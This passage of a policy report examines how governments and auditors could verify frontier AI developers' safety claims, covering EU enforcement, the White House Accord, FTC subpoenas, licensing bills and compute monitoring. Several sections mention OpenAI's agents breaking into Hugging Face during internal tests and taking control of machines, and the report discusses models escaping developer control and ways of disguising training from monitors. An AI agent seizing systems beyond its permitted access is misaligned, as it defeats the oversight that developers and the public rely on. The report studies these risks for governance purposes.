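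By early December, there was no public sign that regulators had used these powers to evaluate a model, order changes to one or impose a fine. That isn't surprising after four months, and the requests may lead to further action. But nobody yet knows how well the stronger powers work, or how a developer would react to an order to withdraw its best model from Europe.

The Commission has some of the expertise it needs. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts will support enforcement, and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The office is still working out what to expect of the outside evaluators developers hire. In June it invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified such evaluators should be.

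The Commission's inspection powers have an odd gap. Mondaq explains that officials can enter a company's premises and interview people when they investigate certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. ChatGPT would presumably be one. But these powers don't apply to investigations of the models themselves. An inspector could apparently visit OpenAI to ask about its chatbot, but not to check how the company protects the underlying model's weights. The AI Office would depend mostly on documents for that.

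The Commission may also hesitate to use its powers. In July it said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. An official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, argued that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

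The Commission is better placed than Gujarat's pollution regulator was, because it can set a fine at any level up to the maximum and start with a small one. An early fine for an incomplete answer would cost a developer little and show other developers that they have to take the requests seriously.

Speed is also a problem. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A request for documents gives the company time to reply, so it can help explain such an attack but will rarely stop it.

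### The White House Accord

The American government has chosen to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The accord is about a page long and commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits".

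Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use and ensure it doesn't hack other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that any problems get fixed. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator separately assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

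This structure is sensible, and the board committee gives someone responsibility for responding to the findings, which many voluntary reviews lack. But the Accord leaves almost everything else to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards themselves. The four layers don't entitle the auditor to particular evidence or require the company to publish the results. OpenAI's narrow agreements with four assessors and Anthropic's much broader one with METR could both satisfy the third layer.

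The public also can't check AI models using the government's own methods. In August, the White House would not publish a framework for evaluating AI models after reviewing it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’* (2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to the Accord's text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

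There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary assessments. Six companies agreed to them in a single afternoon, whereas Illinois's first compulsory audits won't begin until 2028. If the assessments go well, legislators will have working examples to copy. But the Accord has no provision for dealing with a company that appoints a weak auditor or ignores a strong one, and such companies are the reason people want audits.

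The promises may still have some indirect legal effect. California already prohibits large developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois will from 2027. A company that publicly claimed to have all four layers, when its outside auditor had never seen the controls, might break those laws, though a state could enforce them only if someone found out.

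### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices, has used its power to compel evidence from AI developers without waiting for an AI law. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands as well (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

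The FTC can therefore obtain some evidence that Illinois officials can't demand under the state's AI law. An executive who must testify has less freedom to choose which questions to answer than one talking to an invited evaluator. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

But the investigation came after the year's incidents and could not have prevented them. It also relies on consumer protection law, which is well suited to a company that broke a public promise to test a model, but much less useful against one that honestly described a poor safety framework and followed it, because nobody was deceived. And unless the FTC brings a case or publishes its findings, outsiders may never learn what the documents contained.

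### Who can do what

The table lists what each law or pledge itself provides and, for the FTC, what the agency has demanded so far. A contract can give an auditor more than the table shows, and officials may have other powers under general law. Officials in California and New York get reports much like those Illinois will receive, but without an audit.

| | Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Illinois officials | EU AI Office, for models | Outside evaluator under the Accord | FTC |
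|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes, if reasonably necessary for the audit | Only the reports the Act lists, including a redacted audit | Yes, with fines for refusal | By agreement | Yes, by subpoena |
| Enter premises | Only to read documents, if the developer requires it | No | No, only for certain AI systems | By agreement | Not among its known demands |
| Question staff | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; some staff can report to them | No, only for certain AI systems | By agreement | Yes, by demanding testimony |
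| Test models | Not mentioned | No | Yes, with independent experts | By agreement | Not among its known demands |
| Order changes | No, can only recommend them | No, but the attorney general can sue for penalties | Yes | No | Only through a legal case or settlement |
| Stop a release | No | No | Yes, within the EU and in serious cases | No | Only through a legal case or settlement |

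## Licensing developers, licensing auditors, or neither

Nobody in the United States needs official permission to train or release a frontier model. Illinois will be able to fine a developer for breaking the developer's own safety framework, but only after someone discovers the violation. A licence would require the developer to show that it complies before it trains or releases a model.

Licensing changes who loses when evidence is missing. Suppose a developer has no logs to show whether it tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons. An attorney general who sues for a penalty has to prove that the developer skipped the test, and may fail without the logs. If the developer needs a licence, it has to prove that it ran the test, and it will be refused without the logs.

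A government can license the developer, the model or the auditor. A licensed developer, like a bank, has to satisfy a regulator about its staff, security and procedures. These change slowly, so the approval stays accurate for a while. A licence for a model, like approval of a medicine, covers one product, and the developer needs a new licence if the product changes a lot. If only auditors need licences, developers can still train and release what they like, but they have to hire a government-approved auditor.

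### The case for licensing developers

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gives three reasons why it may be too late to act after a model is released: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is on sale, and nobody can recall the weights once copies have spread. The paper discusses licences to train models and to release them, and notes that governments already license airlines, drug makers and banks. In May 2023 Sam Altman told American senators that he would support a new agency to license the most capable models.

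The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the closest thing to a model licence now before Congress. It would require a developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to submit it to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The developer would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Release would depend on taking part in the tests, not on reaching a particular score. MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, supports the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), partly because it would create a public body that tracks what AI can do.

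Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their bill, introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks, and would ban the release of superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for a licence that applies before a model is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, which a licence to release a model would not have covered. A licence to train a model, or the licensing scheme that Wills describes, might have covered those tests.

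### China's filing system

China already requires some generative AI services to get approval before launch. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is legally a filing, but in practice the company can't launch until the regulator accepts it. The company tests its own model, or pays someone else to, and sends the results to a provincial office, which runs its own checks before the national regulator decides. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services.

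The system has definite pass marks. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks and requires companies to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The company tests the model on 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. The last rule prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

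These marks suit the risks on the list, which mostly concern content such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for instructions for making a pathogen. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a dangerous system used only inside the company would need no filing.

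China's experience is good evidence that a government can make hundreds of services wait for approval and still have a thriving AI industry. It is much weaker evidence on whether a licence would prevent a catastrophe. The wait can also be long. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, although part of the delay was because the government was still writing the rules.

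### Barriers, delay and the missing pass mark

Applying for a licence costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If an application took $5 million in staff time and legal fees, it would use 0.1 per cent of a year's revenue at a company that earns $5 billion, and 10 per cent at one that earns $50 million. Established developers might welcome a rule that keeps rivals out. A government can exempt smaller companies, but then a small company with a very capable model would not need a licence.

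Delay matters more in AI than in most licensed industries. A three-month review is short for a medicine that doctors will prescribe for decades, but an AI model may be out of date within a year. If every important change to a model needed new approval, developers would have a reason to put off safety fixes as well as new features.

A licensing office also has to approve or refuse each model, so it needs a standard for how safe is safe enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that another proposed federal framework depends on methods for audits and severe-risk tests that do not yet exist. Without a standard, an auditor can still usefully list a company's weaknesses, as METR did for Anthropic, but a licensing official would have to approve or block models without knowing whether they were safe.

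### Licensing the auditors instead

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, developed another approach with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets", a government decides what results it wants, such as an acceptable level of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve them. The law requires each AI company to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government takes away the licence of any that gets poor results. Officials still need to judge those results, but they don't have to invent every test themselves.

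Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, adopted much of this in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft for the US House of Representatives. They released the 269-page draft on 4 June, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, would license "independent verification organizations". An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods. Before granting a licence, the Center's director would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

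Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and be audited every six months. Unlike the Illinois audit, this one would cover adequacy as well as compliance. The auditor could see unredacted records, examine systems and question staff, and would send its report to the director. If the auditor later learned that a finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report the change, which partly solves the problem of findings going out of date.

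A developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so refusing the auditor access for 30 days could cost $30 million. The draft authorises $100 million a year for the Center from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to provide the money. The Center could also charge fees to auditors and large developers.

States could not enforce any law that specifically regulates how companies develop AI models. This ban and the audit requirement would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Since the first audit might come a year after the law passed, each developer might be audited only four or five times before the requirement expired.

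The draft also sets a standard for passing. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh the expected losses from catastrophe. Suppose a model should bring $20 billion of benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3 per cent the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet measure such a chance well enough to tell 1 per cent from 3. Many people would also be alarmed that a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster could pass. And because the test compares only the totals, a developer could pass without taking a cheap precaution that would halve the risk.

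### Will licensed auditors compete to be lenient?

A developer that has to hire a licensed auditor will still be tempted to choose a lenient one. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and the auditors filed false reports even though they risked losing their certificates.

Supporters of regulatory markets think auditors should be judged by results. Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, praises a system in which verifiers can improve their methods but lose their licences if their work fails in practice. This works well for common accidents, but catastrophes are hopefully too rare to show which auditors are good.

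If five developers use a careless auditor and each has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year, the chance of no catastrophe in three years is 0.99¹⁵, or 86 per cent. With a careful auditor who cut each developer's yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, it would be 98.5 per cent. The government could therefore learn very little from three years without a catastrophe about which kind of auditor it had licensed. It would have to look at near misses, such as break-ins that did little harm, and have someone repeat a sample of the audits.

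The *FRONTIER Act*, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July, grew out of the safety part of their June draft and gives auditors more reason to report problems. The draft would have required the director to revoke an auditor's licence if the models it verified turned out not to be safe enough, apparently even if the developer had ignored its warnings. Under the new bill, the auditor keeps its licence if it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. It must also send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which leaves less room to bargain over the wording. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there are enough auditors and whether they are independent.

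The developer still chooses its auditor. Officials could order an extra assessment to check an earlier one, but the bill doesn't clearly let them assign it to a different firm. They might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three firms had one. The duty to hire a licensed auditor begins a year after the government licenses the first firm able to take on a client, so it never begins if no firm qualifies.

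Both versions protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because few firms would take the work if one disaster could bankrupt them. But with this much protection, losing the licence is almost the only penalty for a careless audit. The most useful addition would be to have the licensing office appoint the auditor, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

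### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own bill. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The evaluators would not need a licence, and neither will Illinois's auditors.

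Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but thinks licensing is the bare minimum. He expects that without it, auditors would compete to offer developers "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. He also liked parts of the proposal, including better access for auditors and a requirement that developers employ them continuously. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his comments at length.

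The FRONTIER Act, the main rival, also wouldn't require every auditor to be licensed. Developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, which an unlicensed firm could carry out. Only those that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would need a licensed auditor, who would review adequacy at least every six months. The bill would also make it unlawful for companies in either group to develop or operate a frontier model without filing a form and paying a fee. This is registration rather than a safety licence, because the form mainly covers addresses, owners and contacts.

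| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves auditors | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Department of Commerce, but only for adequacy reviews of the largest developers | Nobody; evaluators register with Commerce |
| How often they report | Every six months | Yearly on compliance; at least every six months on adequacy | Periodically |
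| Who can stop a model | A court, if the attorney general sues over a violation | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| State laws it overrides | Those on model development, for three years | Those on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date | Those on the same three subjects |

The two later bills differ most in how the government could stop a model. Under either bill, an auditor who decides that a model is about to escape its developer's control and attack a power grid could take up to 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce. That is more than five times as long as OpenAI's agents took to gain control of several groups of machines at Hugging Face.

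Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model immediately, without warning the developer if the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days. This provisional order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. Anyone who broke an order could be penalized up to $10 million a day. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other agency or official could suspend it.

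Both bills set a similar threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. In Anthropic's draft, the danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The break-in at Hugging Face probably wouldn't have met either bill's threshold.

### The critics and the company

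Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that Anthropic's draft would leave people less protected than they are now, because it would stop states from suspending a dangerous model and make it very hard for the federal government to do so. He also objected that a judge would have to consider the harm to the developer but not the harm to the public from leaving the model running. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, questioned whether the draft was at least as strong as the framework Anthropic published in June, which was the company's own condition for overriding state laws (Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026)).

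David Sacks, by contrast, said that the draft's lower threshold for what counts as a frontier system could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on 18 October, and Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces much of his reply. Cimino promised to rewrite the draft bill's provisions on state laws so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down its models. He accepted that it was probably time to look again at the threshold for harm. He wrote that the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping" and would soon propose requirements for evaluators, but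 he did not commit the company to licensing them.

Cimino defended the court's role by arguing that the power to halt a model is open to abuse. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June used export controls to make it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock also accepts that weakening the emergency power might make sense if one doesn't trust a president to use it responsibly.

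Zvi draws the opposite lesson from the suspension in June. Since the government can already improvise a way to stop a model, he would rather have a formal procedure that lets developers quickly challenge an order in court. The FRONTIER Act provides only part of this, because it would bar federal officials from using any other power to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophe, but developers generally couldn't challenge a provisional order in court. A politically motivated order could therefore keep a product off the market for up to 45 days. ARI's 72-hour limit, after which a court must approve any extension, looks like a better compromise because it lets officials act first but brings in a judge within days.

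The effect on state laws may be harder to settle. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act would override fewer kinds of law, but it would still override the Illinois audit.

### Where the bills stand

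None of these bills is law. Obernolte and Trahan split the June draft into separate bills, and Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and perhaps a full House vote in December. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

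Anthropic's bill was still an early, private draft in November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

Any bill that Congress has not passed by the start of January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, which should help those who want stronger rules, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

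## Verifying the commitments of compute providers

Several American AI laws and bills apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could cross that threshold without telling anyone, but the company that owns the chips would probably notice because it bills the developer for using them. Compute providers can therefore help verify what developers do. They also make their own safety commitments, which someone has to verify.

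### What providers can promise and what they know

Banks must check who their customers are, keep records and act against illegal payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar duties for compute providers, limited to the few customers that use enough chips to build or run frontier models. A provider could promise to identify these customers and their ultimate owners, and to tell the government when a customer starts a very large training run. It could also promise to protect the model weights that customers store with it, and to keep its chips in the data centres it has declared.

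The compute provider and the developer share the job of protecting model weights. The provider guards the building, keeps the hardware up to date and stops customers from reaching each other's machines, while the developer decides which of its staff can access the weights. An auditor who examines only one of them could miss the weaker one. Heim and colleagues think that good practice on both sides will stop most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not government-backed hackers.

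A provider's records are useful because the developer didn't write them. Billing data show how many chips a customer had and for how long, and are very hard for the customer to alter. Providers also track power use and network traffic to maintain their equipment, and some record how heavily each chip is used. In 2025 METR could not confirm Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into Claude Opus 4. Part of each estimate was a judgement about better training methods, but the companies that supplied the chips could have checked the raw amount.

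These records are much less useful for verifying safety tests. Testing whether a model would help someone build biological weapons uses very little computing power compared with training, and a provider normally can't look at its customers' code or data. Newer chips offer "confidential computing", which could eventually let a developer prove that it ran a particular test without revealing the model. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated this in ordinary commercial use.

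Providers may also have reasons to protect a developer. Google, for example, trains its own models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when the provider and developer are one company. A separate provider might also hesitate to report its largest customer.

### Security audits of cloud companies

Cloud companies already pay outsiders to check their security. Most commonly, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and issues a SOC 2 report. A Type I report describes the controls on a single date and judges whether their design is sound. A Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

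Suppose a provider says it revokes departing employees' access to its data centres within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor confirms on 1 March that the rule exists and that a system is in place to apply it. For a Type II report, the auditor takes a sample of people who left during the year and checks when their passes stopped working. The Type II report is much better evidence, but it still describes the past, and a customer may not read it until months after the period ended.

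FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying the cloud services that federal agencies use, adds monitoring between assessments. Under its older process, a FedRAMP-recognised private assessor tested a service against a long list of controls and recommended whether to approve it. After approval, the provider scanned its systems for weaknesses every month and had another assessment every year.

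FedRAMP is now reforming this arrangement. It started a pilot called 20x early in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *What New Changes Are Coming to FedRAMP in 2026* (2025), and wide-ranging new rules took effect on 4 July 2026. Under 20x, providers show that they meet "key security indicators", which specify results but not methods. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires a provider to keep reviewing whether its security training works. Providers supply much of the evidence automatically. The assessor examines both the indicators and the systems that check them, which matters because an automatic pass is weak evidence if the check behind it is poor.

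When FedRAMP itself makes the decision, assessors verify the evidence and explain their findings but no longer recommend for or against certification, according to FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation*. The provider maintains the record of their findings, and the assessors must confirm that it hasn't changed their meaning. Assessors may give general advice but can't tell a provider that a particular design will pass. This reduces the risk of an auditor judging its own advice, as may have happened at Jensen Farms.

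FedRAMP now gives more weight to monitoring. Its *What's Changing in 2026* explains that the programme renamed "continuous monitoring" as "ongoing certification" because the old term had come to mean little more than scans. A provider that neglects ongoing certification loses its certificate. Elevate's *FedRAMP Continuous Monitoring 2026 Changes* says new rules on finding and fixing weaknesses become compulsory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. The assessment firm Schellman describes the change as replacing a yearly rush of paperwork with quarterly check-ins and a steady supply of evidence.

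The reform is looser in some respects. Providers can now set many detailed requirements for themselves, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that they no longer have to report incidents in which a loss of confidentiality was merely possible. Most enforcement begins in January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the new system finds more problems.

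FedRAMP is still a good template for AI, because it combines private assessors with a public body that can withdraw a certificate the provider needs for government business. But the certificate shows only that a service is secure enough for federal data, not that it could stop a foreign intelligence agency from getting a frontier model's weights, or what the provider's customers are training.

### Customer checks

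An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 makes customer checks much more important for data centres abroad. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is strict, because in 90 days 750 such chips could perform only about 2 per cent of the 10²⁶ operations that American AI laws use as a threshold.

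The supplier must ask whether the data centre's customers belong to those countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping anything. If the data centre takes on such a customer after delivery, it needs a licence, even though its chips haven't moved.

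The rule aims to keep computing power from rival countries, so it doesn't give the government information about what American developers train at home. Its legal basis is also uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, previously advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

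Company registers and other public records can reveal a hidden owner before a sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends such searches but warns that they can't serve as ongoing monitoring. A customer can pass every check and still start an undeclared training run months later.

### Where the chips are

An inspector can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that no chips are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that governments could begin such visits immediately if they had access. But the visits need a lot of staff, and Avellar would reserve them for the riskiest exports. A video tour is cheaper but easier to fake.

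Software can estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. Satellite positioning is less suitable because it is easier to deceive and its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

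IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a system for verifying chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The system's main gap is that it cannot locate a chip before it is plugged in, while it is in a lorry or a warehouse. Avellar suggests using the software routinely and sending inspectors when it finds something odd, which seems a sensible way to use a small number of inspectors.

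On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software for American government audits. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery. The software checks which chips a company has and where they are, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

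The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location check. It would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies, or signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). In March 2026 the semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it.

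### What the chips are doing

A chip that stays in its declared place could still be used to train an undeclared model. Heim and colleagues describe how a provider might recognise a frontier training run without reading any code. In 2024, they expected such a run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the machines and little to or from the internet. The provider could ask the customer to declare its workload, compare the declaration with the patterns it observes, and investigate any mismatch.

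Automatic classification works well in the laboratory. One system that Heim and colleagues cite distinguished ten AI model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. They warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Research has since improved on this, at least on a small scale. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip, recorded 23.4 hours of its current, and trained a program to recognise permitted work and raise an alarm at anything else. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm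 in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

A verifier that owns the sensor doesn't have to trust the operator's software. This is the sensor's main advantage over the counters built into the chips, which *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes as vulnerable because the operator controls the software that reads them. Earlier classifiers were 97 or 98 per cent accurate on ordinary training, but Kimpson reports that one detected only 43 per cent of training disguised in a way it hadn't learned.

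Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a very small model, and didn't include an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work, because a corrupted recording can prevent the monitor from raising an alarm when it should. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run should trigger alarms on thousands of chips together, so a verifier could look for that pattern and ignore isolated alarms, but Kimpson didn't test this.

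An older proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), would have each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it holds in memory. The developer keeps a full record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector then picks chips at random and asks the developer to match each fingerprint to a run. The two sides securely check whether retraining the model from the developer's record would produce the same weights.

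The inspector could check a random sample of chips, much as an auditor samples logs. Checking about 300 would very probably reveal a forbidden run that used 1 per cent of all the chips. But the chips have to save the fingerprints, and many chips already sold lack the security features this requires.

Both sensors and chips need records that nobody can change without being detected. A tamper-evident log stores a short code with each entry, calculated from all the entries before it. If someone changes Tuesday's entry, every later code stops matching, and an inspector who noted the code on Friday will see the difference. The log can't show that Tuesday's entry was true when the device wrote it, so inspectors also have to check the device. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests sealed cases that show whether they have been opened, and visits to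 look for unmetered power cables and generators.

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could evade the technical methods until much more research is done. They think interviews and whistleblower programmes could be ready soonest, because these need little new technology. A large AI project usually involves hundreds of people who might report a violation, but nobody knows how many would.

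### Compute accounting

Compute accounting adds up everything a set of chips could have done and subtracts what their owner says they did. The remainder is the most that an undeclared training run could have used. The calculation has four inputs:

available operations = chips × time × speed × utilisation

Speed is the theoretical maximum number of operations a chip can perform each second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

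A provider with 100,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100 at 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform 7.78 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at full speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform 3.11 × 10²⁶.

Suppose the provider declares one large training run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and another 1.2 × 10²⁶ for everything else, such as running chatbots. The total is 2.7 × 10²⁶, which leaves 0.41 × 10²⁶ unaccounted for. If all these figures are right, nobody can have used these chips for an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations in those 90 days.

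Utilisation is the weak point. The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either changes it a lot.

| Assumed utilisation | Available operations | Remainder after declared work |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2.72 × 10²⁶ | 0.02 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 3.11 × 10²⁶ | 0.41 × 10²⁶ |
| 45% | 3.50 × 10²⁶ | 0.80 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 3.89 × 10²⁶ | 1.19 × 10²⁶ |

If the chips actually ran at 50 per cent utilisation, the remainder would nearly triple and could hide a run above the threshold. It becomes large enough to do so at about 48 per cent.

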